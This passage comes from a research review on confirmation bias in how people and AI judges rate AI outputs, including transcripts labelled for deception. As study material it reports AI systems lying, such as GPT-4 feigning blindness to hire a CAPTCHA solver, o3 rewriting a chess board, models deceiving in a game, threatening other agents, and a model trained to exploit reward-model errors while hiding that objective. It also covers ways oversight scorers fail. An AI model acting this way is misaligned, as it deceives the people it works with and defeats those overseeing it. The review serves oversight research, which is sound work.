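People could also exaggerate their confidence without losing money. Recchia and colleagues report that people in the first wave earned $17.50 per question whatever they answered. Those in the second wave could earn another $15 for each correct answer, but the bonus depended only on which option they favoured, so someone who believed the probability was 0.70 would have earned just as much by reporting 0.99. Confidence in wrong answers rose in the second wave too, so paying for correct answers didn't prevent it. But part of the rise may be in what people reported rather than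 in what they believed.

The most informative participants would be those who still favoured the other option after reading the model's answer. Confirmation bias would make them surer of their own choice as they researched the question, whereas deference would move them towards the model's. Among people who already agreed with the model, both would produce the same rise in confidence. Recchia and colleagues collected the three probabilities needed for this comparison. However, random error in the second probability would also make people who disagreed with the model seem to move towards it, so a new study should assign starting beliefs at random.

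### Confidence after agreement and contradiction

In *What's the Difference?*, a study of self-diagnosis, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two biases by comparing how people react when an AI agrees with them and when it contradicts them. Each of the 81 participants diagnosed eight fictional patients. For each patient, they read a short description, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recorded AI recommendation in a human-like or machine-like voice, and chose and rated again. The researchers had written a recommendation for every option so that the AI could agree with each person's first choice in half the cases and contradict it in the other half.

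The voice made no detectable difference, but people changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the AI contradicted them and 1.2% when it agreed. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues accept that deference alone could explain this. Their main evidence for confirmation bias is that confidence rose by 0.96 points after agreement but fell by only 0.09 after contradiction. They argue that people who were purely deferring would have changed their confidence by similar amounts in both directions.

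This argument is flawed because people who switch diagnoses are then rating their confidence in the new one. People who kept their diagnosis after a contradiction lowered their confidence by 0.36 points on average. People who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. The small average fall in confidence combines these two opposite changes.

Unbiased people can produce the same pattern. Suppose the AI names the correct diagnosis 70% of the time and each of the two wrong ones 15% of the time. The table shows the results for two people who follow Bayes' rule and start by assigning equal probability to the two diagnoses they didn't choose.

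| Initial confidence in the chosen diagnosis | After the AI agrees | After the AI contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.61, in the AI's diagnosis |
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.51, in the original diagnosis |
| Average change | +0.25 | −0.06 |

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also compared only the cases in which people kept their diagnosis, and agreement still raised confidence by 1.08 points more than contradiction did. This is better evidence, since both ratings are about the same diagnosis. But people who keep their diagnosis after the AI contradicts it probably trust the AI less than average, so they have little reason to lower their confidence. Almost everyone keeps their diagnosis after agreement, including those who trust the AI a lot. The difference in confidence may therefore partly reflect differences in trust.

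The study also can't show whether people became too confident. The researchers didn't score any diagnosis as correct, and the scripted recommendations had no error rate from which to calculate how much people's confidence should have changed.

Measuring belief in the same claim throughout would be clearer. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people use a slider to show how strongly they believed a claim before and after reading an AI response. This distinguishes changing sides from becoming more or less sure. Many people moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misunderstood what it was. Researchers who don't check for such misunderstandings could mistake them for resistance to the AI.

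### Paying for probabilities about people's ages

In another experiment, people reacted more strongly when an AI contradicted them than when it agreed. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 people 160 photographs each. Participants stated the probability that the person in the photograph was over 21, saw an AI recommendation of either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs. The researchers paid for one randomly chosen belief under the binarized scoring rule and told participants only that honest answers gave them the best chance of the $6 bonus.

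The AI was right about 76% of the time. It correctly identified 83% of the people over 21 and 70% of those under 21. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.83/0.30, or about 2.8, for a recommendation of "over 21" and 0.70/0.17, or about 4.1, for "under 21", each in favour of the recommended answer. The table compares people's approximate average reactions with what these ratios imply.

| Initial belief that the person is over 21 | AI's recommendation | Average belief afterwards | Under Bayes' rule |
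|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Over 21 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| 0.45 | Over 21 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 0.65 | Over 21 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| 0.98 | Under 21 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

People showed the opposite of the pattern that confirmation bias would produce. They overreacted when the AI contradicted a belief they were nearly certain of, but reacted too little when they were less sure. Once they thought it at least 62% likely that someone was over 21, a recommendation that agreed with them had no detectable effect on average.

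The Bayesian figures are only rough, because they were calculated as if the AI's errors were unrelated to people's. Both judged the same photographs, and both may misjudge a 30-year-old who looks 18. If so, agreement is weaker evidence than the table indicates, and contradiction may be stronger evidence. Random error could also explain some of the overreaction. People typically gave their initial answer in about four seconds, so some of the extreme answers were probably careless, and people may have looked again when the AI contradicted them.

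Participants would have done better to trust the AI more. Their accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2% after they saw its recommendations, but stayed well below the AI's. Telling half of them the AI's accuracy made little difference to how they revised their beliefs.

Kovach and colleagues give some of the best evidence on how people weigh advice from an AI, because they collected many probability estimates and paid people to report them truthfully. But the AI's recommendations were only a few words long, which left almost nothing to interpret. The experiment therefore can't show whether people paid the same way would read a long, ambiguous transcript as supporting what they already believe.

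### Judges who start with true or false beliefs

The AI was usually right in the experiments by Kovach and Recchia and their colleagues, so people had good reason to trust it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) removed this reason by making the AI defend true and false statements equally often. They studied 507 people and ten topics in science and technology. They first asked participants what they believed about a topic in general, such as whether humans have built supersonic aircraft, and balanced the groups so that about half began with a true belief and half with a false one.

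Participants then chose between two more specific statements, one true and one false. In one condition, they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 that defended opposite statements. In another, they questioned a single copy that defended one of the statements. They then chose again.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debates, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. Carro and colleagues also report that the single adviser made people more confident, even though someone who always believed the adviser would be right only half the time. But a participant who assumed the adviser was usually right could have become more confident without confirmation bias.

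The evidence that debate helps is weaker than the 16-point rise suggests. Of the 92 people, 38 answered correctly at first and 53 at the end. If many of the initial answers were guesses, the group may have started below 50% partly by bad luck, and guessing again would have brought it closer to 50%. If all 92 people had guessed, at least 53 would still be right about 9% of the time, so it isn't clear that the final accuracy was above chance.

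The experiment also can't isolate confirmation bias, because the researchers measured participants' beliefs rather than assigning them. Participants who started with true beliefs may have known more about science or read more carefully. Each false general belief made the corresponding false statement more plausible, so people who held the belief could reasonably need more persuasion.

Carro and colleagues assigned beliefs to AI judges by describing the beliefs in the models' instructions. After the judges read debates, accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% for copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with true beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for copies with false beliefs. Both groups moved towards their assigned beliefs, as confirmation bias predicts. But with a single adviser, both moved away from them, as accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with true beliefs and rose from 11% to 21% with false ones. The researchers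 instructed the models to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise it if they read strong enough reasons, so these results may partly reflect how the models handled conflicting instructions. The results are weak evidence about human judges.

### Attitudes to AI and the effort of correcting it

People's general attitudes to AI may matter more than their recent experience of a particular system. Beck and colleagues had people accept an AI's figures from company reports or flag them as wrong. Whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong made no meaningful difference. Attitudes to AI, measured in only some participants, predicted performance better than anything else the researchers examined. Sceptics caught errors more reliably and were more accurate overall than people who favoured automation.

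This is what we would expect if people's beliefs about AI affect how they check its work, but the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may simply be more careful in general. They may also flag more figures, which would raise their accuracy if errors were common enough. Participants could only accept or flag a figure, so their answers don't show how confident they were or how much the evidence changed their views.

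The study also shows why acceptance is a poor measure of belief. Beck and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to type in the correct figure whenever they flagged an error. These participants made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. A bonus for high accuracy made no meaningful difference to performance. The typing requirement made disagreeing with the AI more work without giving participants any new reason to trust it, so a researcher who counted acceptances could easily mistake reluctance to type for deference or confirmation bias.

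## Labelling deception and misalignment in transcripts

People who label deception have to interpret the model's behaviour, and their beliefs about AI can easily affect their interpretation. Researchers can't look up whether a model meant to deceive someone, as they could look up the answer to a question about contract law.

### Lessons from ape-language research

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warn that this may be happening in research on AI scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. They compare this research with earlier attempts to teach language to apes.

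In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe like their own child and taught her American Sign Language. She learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird", which looked like a phrase she had invented. But ape researchers at the time mostly recorded their animals' most impressive behaviour, without working out how often such combinations of signs would occur by chance.

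Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. He documented every interaction between Nim and his trainers in a form he could count. When he reviewed the videos and the numbers, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. In one famous "sentence" of 16 signs, Nim just asked for an orange over and over. He may simply have kept signing until he got what he wanted. After Terrace published his results in 1979, funders abandoned the field.

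The trainers' cues changed what Nim did, and their hopes changed how they interpreted it. A researcher can likewise write a prompt that pushes a model into bad behaviour, and then read too much into the result. A rater needs to see the whole prompt to notice such a push.

Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming relies too much on anecdotes. In a well-known example, GPT-4 pretended to be blind while trying to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. The transcript isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie.

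Even a genuine example may be weak evidence if researchers picked it from many transcripts. Suppose a scheming model writes a certain incriminating passage in one transcript out of 50, and a harmless model does so in one out of 500. In a randomly chosen transcript, the passage has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of scheming. But if researchers search 1,000 transcripts from one model, they will almost certainly find such a passage if the model is scheming, and they will find one 86% of the time if it is harmless. The example they publish then has a ratio of only about 1.2. A count would be much more informative, since they should expect about 20 such passages from the scheming model and 2 from the harmless one.

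Many experiments also lack a comparison that could rule out a more ordinary explanation. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, the researchers counted some unexpected moves as hacking because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, but these may just have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues do accept the same study's finding that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. Other experiments give a model conflicting goals, such as solving maths problems and shutting itself down. A model that wavers between them may look sinister, but it might waver just as much if it were told to recommend one dessert and also that another was better. If so, the wavering has a likelihood ratio close to 1, which makes it weak evidence of misalignment.

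Some disputes are about what a model left out. Researchers had a model in a simulated company write favourable comments about the company's research. Later, as part of an audit, they asked it to report any unethical requests, and it didn't mention the comments. The researchers called this spontaneous deception, but Summerfield and colleagues point out that the model may not have considered the request unethical.

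Summerfield and colleagues infer a risk of confirmation bias from the researchers' circumstances, but their criticisms don't show that the researchers were biased. Most of the papers come from a small, tight-knit group worried about advanced AI, and nobody has tested whether these researchers would have read the same transcripts differently if they had held other beliefs. People who doubt that models scheme can misread transcripts too. Summerfield and colleagues favour simple explanations over complex ones, which may help a rater choose a prior but not judge how strong the evidence in a transcript is.

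### Objections to the comparison

Summerfield and colleagues also answer eight objections they expect from other researchers. One is that anecdotes are good enough for studying worst cases. They reply that when a tennis player calls an opponent's good serve out, we need to know whether it keeps happening to tell cheating from a mistake. But a single sound example can show that a model is capable of a behaviour. Researchers who ran an experiment on insider trading claimed only this, calling their result "an existence proof" and drawing no conclusion about how often such behaviour occurs.

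Another objection is that scheming could be catastrophic, so researchers should accept weaker evidence of it. Summerfield and colleagues answer that the stakes shouldn't change how researchers assess the evidence. A lab can respect both points by separating its beliefs from its decisions. If missing a scheming model would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the lab should act once the probability of scheming exceeds 1%, without exaggerating that probability.

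Some researchers may object that models openly describe their schemes in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. Summerfield and colleagues find this suggestive but note that such reasoning may only partly reflect what determines the answer. They give more weight to the objection that AI, unlike a chimpanzee, is improving quickly, so running every possible control could delay a warning until it is of little use. They still think the field currently favours speed too much.

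### How the definition affects the count

Some later work addresses several of these criticisms. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) counted deception in 392 runs of a game in which nobody had told the models to deceive. Four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth most to an agent alone in the room. An agent that chooses the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. Only one agent knows which room is the death room.

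Casey and colleagues classified the informed agent as deceptive in 73% of runs. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6.

These figures depend heavily on a broad definition of deception that includes keeping quiet. In 69% of its runs, Grok 4.6 only stayed silent or went along with a plan that sent another agent to the death room. Of the 392 runs, 4 fell into the categories for false statements and false offers. There were probably more lies than that, because a run in which the agent both lied and proposed the death room to someone is categorised as a proposal. A rater who thinks deception requires a lie would get a much lower total, even if they understood every message correctly. The informed agent's instructions also told it to maximise its score, so some raters would see its silence as ordinary play.

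The labelling procedure limits how much a judge's expectations can affect the result. Three language models labelled each message without knowing the sender's role, which room was dangerous or how the game ended. Fixed rules then combined the labels with the game's records to classify the run.

To check the automatic classification, three people classified 24 of the runs using the same rules. They agreed with it 75%, 83% and 96% of the time. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the lowest figure is 55% to 88%. Most disagreements concerned two rules: how to tell whether the informed agent had started a harmful plan or only endorsed it, and whether a deceptive act still counted if the agent later gave a warning.

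### Agreement and kappa

Raters agreed much less in *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026). In most of the paper's experiments, one AI agent tried to get another to approve a request that the second agent had good reason to reject, such as releasing insecure code. A language model, the scorer, then labelled the persuasion, threats and false claims in the transcripts.

To check the scorer, Smith and colleagues had 247 online annotators rate 300 transcripts. Annotators first answered up to four yes/no questions from their own reading. They then saw the passages the scorer had flagged, with its labels, and judged whether each label was correct. Two different annotators rated each of 53 transcripts, and the table shows how much they agreed.

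| What the annotators judged | Agreement between two annotators | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own reading: the agent used persuasion | 58% | 0.17 |
| Own reading: the agent made a threat | 77% | 0.39 |
| Own reading: the agent refused an instruction | 66% | 0.08 |
| Own reading: the agent changed its proposal | 72% | 0.09 |
| Own reading: all four questions | 68% | 0.27 |
| Scorer's labels: false claims | 77% | 0.01 |
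| Scorer's labels: all kinds | 76% | 0.14 |

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. If p_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each answered at random but said "yes" as often as they actually do, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Annotators answered "yes" to 33% of the questions about their own reading. Two people answering "yes" at random at that rate would both say "yes" 11% of the time and both say "no" 45% of the time, so they would agree on 56% of questions. The annotators actually agreed on 68%, which is 12 percentage points above chance out of a possible 44, so kappa is about 0.27.

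Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the answers are the same. The kappa of 0.01 for false claims implies that annotators accepted about 87% of those labels. Two people who each accepted 87% at random would agree 77% of the time, about as often as the annotators did. Both annotators would have rejected only about two of the 108 labels, the number expected by chance, so they showed almost no agreement about which labels were wrong.

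But careful raters can also have a low kappa. Suppose two raters each judge 90% of labels correctly and make independent mistakes. They will agree on 82% of labels. If half the labels are right, their kappa is 0.64, but if 95% are right, it is only 0.25. The raters are equally accurate in both cases, but the second set contains few wrong labels for them to agree on. Kappas from studies with different shares of "yes" answers are therefore hard to compare. The same is true of the 0.71 for the three people who classified the games, which is a Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic for any number of raters.

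Smith and colleagues read 48 of the cases where annotators disagreed with the scorer. They concluded that the scorer was wrong in 12 and attributed almost all the other disagreements to ambiguous instructions. For example, annotators stopped counting an offer to change the proposal once the other agent had rejected it, while the scorer counted offers made at any time. This explanation is plausible, but Smith and colleagues had built the scorer and knew which verdicts it had given, so their expectations could have influenced the count.

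### Independent labels and reviewed verdicts

People can check an automatic judge by labelling transcripts themselves or by reviewing the judge's verdicts. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) did the latter in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained models to persuade a simulated juror to convict defendants in historical London trials, and had another model check the arguments for 11 kinds of misconduct, such as inventing evidence. PhD students specialising in natural language processing then reviewed the second model's verdicts on 30 of these exchanges.

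The students agreed with 95% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.81. For the six most common kinds of misconduct, agreement was 91% and kappa was 0.78. The students must therefore have agreed with almost all the verdicts on the other five kinds, which were probably easy to judge because they seldom occurred.

Reviewers may agree too readily because they start with a hypothesis and can look for passages that support it. Smith and colleagues' form made this particularly easy by linking straight to the passage the scorer had quoted. In the instructions, the researchers told annotators that there were no trick questions and that they weren't hoping for a particular answer. But they also told annotators that their job was to say whether the scorer was right, and the only worked example showed a correct label.

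Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time, people who label independently are right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the judge's. The judge and the human labellers will agree on 74% of cases. If the same people instead review the judge's verdicts and accept half of those they would have disputed, agreement rises to 87%, although the judge is no more accurate than before.

Kappa doesn't correct for reviewers who carelessly accept the judge's verdicts. A reviewer who accepts every verdict produces 100% agreement and a kappa of 1. If careless reviewers label independently, they will often contradict the judge, which lowers both agreement and kappa.

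Review can also fail to reveal what a judge has missed. Smith and colleagues' annotators reviewed only passages that the scorer had flagged, so a scorer that found half of all false claims and labelled them correctly could have got a perfect score. The students in the other study also reviewed verdicts that a kind of misconduct was absent, so they had a chance to catch omissions.

A verdict may also improve people's judgment by directing them to a line they would have overlooked in a long transcript. High agreement after review could therefore reflect greater accuracy, deference, confirmation bias or a mixture of these.

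We can't tell which by comparing these two studies, because the students were specialists checking legal arguments against a fixed list of evidence, while the online annotators read about privacy law and software security, often without knowing the jargon. Smith and colleagues used both methods with the same people. Agreement with the scorer was 75% on the independent questions and 81% on the reviewed labels, but this difference doesn't measure the effect of seeing a verdict, because the questions differed and the review always came second.

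A randomised experiment could measure confirmation bias in raters who label transcripts. Researchers would choose transcripts that have a known answer, such as whether an agent ran the test it reported, and on which two automatic judges disagree. They would randomly show each rater one judge's verdict, the other's or none. Exactly one judge is right about each transcript, so the verdict a rater sees is right half the time and gives no evidence about the answer. The researchers should tell raters this, so that raters have no good reason to follow the verdict.

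If raters still label the same transcript differently depending on the verdict they saw, the verdict has influenced them too much. Researchers would need about 390 raters per verdict, each judging one transcript, to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 45% to 55% at the 5% level. The measured shift would include both deference to the verdict and biased reading of the transcript. Another group could review ordinary verdicts, and comparing them with raters who saw no verdict would show whether review makes people more accurate or only more likely to agree with the verdict.

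### A blind audit of a model with a hidden objective

Raters can also work without knowing what the researchers expect them to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this with a blind auditing game. One team trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models favour, even when it knew users wouldn't want it. (Reward models predict raters' scores in RLHF.) The team invented 52 reward-model errors, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, and taught the model about them through fictional documents. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and hide its objective, and it also exploited the other five.

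Four other teams investigated the model for concerning behaviour without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three could examine the model and its training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not discover it. The difference in access may not explain this, because the teams also varied in size and background. Even if access was irrelevant and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be this one.

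Blinding makes the three successes much more convincing. An auditor who knew the objective could have read it into any recipe with chocolate, but a team that didn't know it would be very unlikely to name such an unusual objective by chance. The trainers graded the reports and weren't blind, but comparing a report with a known objective and a list of errors leaves less room for interpretation than judging whether a model seems deceptive.

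The game doesn't show how often blind auditors raise false alarms, because every team examined the same flawed model. The teams were looking for concerning behaviour and presumably expected to find some. To measure false alarms, researchers would have to give some teams a model with no hidden objective. The game also provides little evidence about reading transcripts, since the successful teams found the answer in a small set of training documents. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that these documents stated the relevant facts explicitly, which may have made the game unrealistically easy for teams with access to them.

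### Why agreement doesn't establish accuracy

Marks and colleagues could grade the reports because they had planted the answer. Without a known answer, researchers often rely on agreement between raters, but groups of raters with very different accuracy can agree equally often.

When the online annotators answered from their own reading, they agreed with each other 68% of the time and with the scorer 75% of the time. If all annotator and scorer errors are independent and equally likely when the right answer is "yes" and when it is "no", each annotator must be right 80% of the time, since two annotators would both be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%. Under the same assumptions, the scorer must be right about 92% of the time, so it is more accurate than the annotators.

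Suppose that on 30% of the questions something, such as a widespread belief about AI or a misleading definition, leads both the annotators and the scorer towards the wrong answer. A misleading definition could affect both because the form gave annotators much the same definitions as the scorer. If everyone gives the same answers as before, only their accuracy changes.

| | Independent errors only | Shared error on 30% of questions |
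|---|---|---|
| Two annotators agree | 68% | 68% |
| An annotator and the scorer agree | 75% | 75% |
| An annotator is right | 80% | 62% |
| The scorer is right | 92% | 67% |

Kappa is also identical in the two columns, because it depends only on the answers and not on the truth.

Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. Suppose half the raters have heard that a model is deceptive and label 80% of its ambiguous transcripts "deceptive", while the other half have heard that it is honest and label only 20% that way. Two randomly chosen raters will agree half the time, with a kappa of 0, the same figures as if every rater had tossed a coin. Only a comparison of the two groups would reveal the 60-point difference.

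## Rating procedures meant to reduce the bias

The obvious way to reduce bias from opposite rumours about a model is to keep raters from hearing them. Other remedies apply while raters read the outputs, when they record a rating, and when the lab combines the results.

### Hiding the model's name and reputation

Blinding means withholding information that raters don't need and that could sway them, such as the model's name and reputation, the study's hypothesis and earlier verdicts. If raters don't know which model wrote a transcript, what they have heard about that model can't influence how they read it, though strong views about AI in general may still do so.

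The most direct evidence comes from *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 505 people identical sets of news comments and randomly varied the information given about the author. Each person rated the logic of 32 comments from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as a false dilemma.

| What people heard about the author | Average rating of the flawed comments |
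|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.40 |
| An AI | 2.53 |
| An AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| A human | 3.35 |
| A human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Sound comments averaged 3.84, with little difference between labels. The "human" label therefore shrank the gap between sound and flawed comments from about 1.4 points to 0.5. People who saw either of the last two labels finished about three minutes sooner, possibly because they trusted the author and checked less.

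Raters of transcripts already know that an AI wrote them, and the experiment didn't test whether naming a particular model has a similar effect. The "AI" label produced nearly the same ratings as no label, so there is no sign that distrust made people too harsh.

Forensic science offers evidence about bias in experts. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Some of those changes may be random error, because examiners can reverse themselves without any new information. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found 29 studies showing confirmation bias across 14 forensic disciplines, and lists ambiguity among the conditions that affect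 whether bias influences a decision. A count of positive studies doesn't measure the size of the bias, but the role of ambiguity is a concern for raters of ambiguous transcripts.

Blinding fails if raters recognise the model anyway. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten language models each pick 20 story ingredients from a list of 200. A simple program identified which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, even though the models had written none of the text. A long transcript in a model's own prose probably contains many more clues.

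A lab can check whether raters can tell which model they are reading by asking them to guess after their last rating. With two equally common models and 200 independent guesses, random guessing would produce 115 or more correct answers about 2% of the time.

### Revealing context in stages

Blinding can also remove information that raters need. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a persistent objection from forensic science that context makes decisions more accurate. In reply, it cites an analysis by Bill Thompson in which irrelevant context lowered examiners' threshold for declaring a match and so markedly raised the risk of convicting an innocent person. But some context is relevant, such as whether the system prompt told an agent to keep quiet about failures, which a rater has to know before judging why the agent kept quiet.

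The letter *Context Management Toolbox* (2015) proposed linear sequential unmasking for forensic laboratories, a procedure that controls the order in which examiners receive information. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. An official investigation blamed circular reasoning, in which examiners let the suspect's clear print guide their reading of the blurred one. According to Itiel Dror in *Biased and Biasing*, this finding was part of the reason the FBI laboratory began to emphasise a linear approach more. Examiners now analyse the evidence before they see the suspect's print.

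*Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extended the method to expert decisions in general. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts should start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For example, a handwriting expert studies the disputed document before looking at the suspect's handwriting.

Transcript raters could first read the whole session, including the system prompt and tool logs, and record a rating. The lab would then tell them how it trained the model, and finally share the model's reputation and any earlier verdicts. Raters could revise their ratings at each stage, but the earlier ratings would stay on file so that anyone could see which information changed their minds.

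The forensic studies show that context can bias experts, which is a good reason to try staged disclosure, but they don't show that staged disclosure makes verdicts more accurate. It also requires a coordinator who sees everything and decides the order in which raters see it. If raters never revise their verdicts, even when a later stage reveals something decisive, they may be defending their first answer.

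### Rating before seeing a verdict

Reviewing an AI's verdict takes particular care because people can agree with it too readily. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) calls this the "rubber-stamp effect" and cites experiments in which people who saw an AI's answer before judging for themselves were more likely to conform to it, even when it was demonstrably wrong. It adds that fatigue and repetition make the effect worse.

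Having raters record their own rating before they see the AI's verdict prevents the verdict from influencing that rating, though the rater's own beliefs still can. The main drawback is the time it takes. If a careful reading takes ten minutes and a review of the AI's verdict takes two, 200 transcripts require 33 hours instead of 7. A lab that doesn't have the time could have people rate a random quarter of the transcripts independently and review the AI's verdicts on the rest. If the AI's verdicts match the reviewed labels much more often than the independent ones, the reviewers may be deferring to the AI.

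*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* also suggests vigilance tests, which reward raters for finding errors in an AI's labels. A lab could add errors by reversing labels at random, but if the AI's labels are right 90% of the time and the lab reverses one in ten, the labels raters see are right only 82% of the time. Raters who know about the reversals should trust these labels less than ordinary ones, so the test may understate how much they normally defer to the AI.

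If raters revise their ratings after seeing a verdict, the lab should check whether they move towards right verdicts more often than towards wrong ones. If they don't, the raters are probably following the verdict without checking it against the transcript.

### Considering the opposite

In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested whether a simple instruction could reduce confirmation bias, using the same kind of death penalty studies as the 1979 experiment. They told some participants to be as objective as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. Asking for objectivity made little difference, but having participants consider the opposite result largely removed the bias.

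In 2000, Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer reported a similar result for anchoring. Car experts who first had to think of arguments against a suggested price were less influenced by it when they valued the car.

A rater reading a transcript could ask, "Would I call this a lie if a model I trusted had written it?" This takes little effort, but the death penalty experiment measured only whether people treated the two sides evenly, not whether their judgments were correct. A stronger version of the idea is to give raters arguments for both sides. When Recchia and colleagues did this, people moved less towards the AI's answer, but their accuracy didn't reliably improve.

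Raters who consider the opposite may also overcorrect, since a determined person can find an innocent explanation for almost anything. Suppose a transcript has a likelihood ratio of 30 in favour of deception, but a rater treats it as 5. Starting from a probability of 0.50, they would reach 0.83 instead of 0.97. A lab can detect this by including some clear transcripts. If raters discount those as heavily as the ambiguous ones, considering the opposite has made them conservative.

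### Separating the reading from the prior

A lab can try to reduce confirmation bias by designing the rating form for two people. One person reads the transcript and estimates how many of 100 deceptive models would write something like it, and how many of 100 careless models would. A second person, who hasn't read the transcript, combines these estimates with the prior probabilities of deception and carelessness.

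The table shows why this prevents double counting. The last column gives the probability estimate that a rater starting at 0.80 would report after reading only that transcript.

| Transcript | Of 100 deceptive models | Of 100 careless models | Likelihood ratio | Rater's probability of deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

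The three ratios multiply to 1, so the transcripts cancel out, and a team that starts at a probability of 0.80 should stay there. Three raters might each read one transcript and report only their probabilities, which correspond to odds of 6, 4 and 2.67. If the team multiplies its own odds of 4 by these, it gets 256 to 1, or a probability of 0.996. The team becomes almost certain without any net evidence because it has counted the same prior four times.

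A lab that has only the probabilities can still recover the ratios if it knows each rater's prior. For example, dividing odds of 6 by prior odds of 4 again gives 1.5. But any random error in the reported prior then causes an error in the ratio.

The division of labour prevents arithmetic mistakes, but it doesn't stop a suspicious reader from answering 40 and 20 when the right answer is 30 and 20. People may also be bad at estimating such frequencies. Small errors compound if the lab multiplies many ratios, so 200 ratios that are each 5% too high will inflate the odds by a factor of about 17,000. The lab should try the procedure on planted-behaviour models. If the combined ratios favour deception for a model known to be careless, the readers' estimates aren't accurate enough to multiply.

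### Modelling what raters believe

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose leaving raters' mistaken beliefs alone and correcting for them afterwards. They mention an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some approved because the hand seemed to be holding the ball, when it was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew what these people believed could treat their approval as a reward for grasping, not for what the hand actually did.

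In the model, each output has features, and the rater's score depends on which features the rater thinks it has:

score = sum over features of (believed strength × value to the rater)

The output's true worth is the same sum with the actual strengths. The developer knows the scores and wants to learn the values.

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a rater misses a security vulnerability in computer code. For illustration, suppose the rater values working code at +3 and a vulnerability at −5. The code works, so the rater gives it 3, although it is worth −2 to them. A developer who assumes the score accounts for the vulnerability will conclude that vulnerabilities do no harm. If the developer knows that the rater missed it, they can conclude only that working code is worth 3, and the value of a vulnerability could still be anything, even positive.

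Lang and Forré call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. It consists of all the changes in values that would leave every score the same but alter the true worth of something the AI might do. Here, one more example removes it. If the rater sees similar code, notices the vulnerability and scores the code −2, the developer can work out that a vulnerability is worth −5. A developer who ignored the rater's beliefs would see two equivalent pieces of code with scores of 3 and −2, and might average the scores and so value the vulnerability at −2.5.

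The ambiguity generally disappears if the features raters perceive vary enough across the outputs they score to reveal the value of every feature that matters. Background knowledge can fill gaps, for instance if the developer knows that two features have equal and opposite values.

The same method could in principle correct for confirmation bias. If a lab knew that a suspicious rater had seen an intention to deceive in a neutral transcript, it could interpret the rater's low score as disapproval of deception rather than as evidence about the transcript. But it is hard to find out what each rater believes about each transcript. Lang and Forré suggest that a more flexible model of beliefs, perhaps built from a language model's internal representations, could replace an exact one, though it might leave more ambiguity. Their paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show that the method works with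 real raters.

A lab can ask raters to write next to each score what they think the AI did, which takes little extra work. If the lab then builds a model of the raters' beliefs to correct their scores, it should test whether that model predicts their scores on new transcripts. If it predicts them poorly, the corrections can't be trusted.

### AI judges as a neutral check

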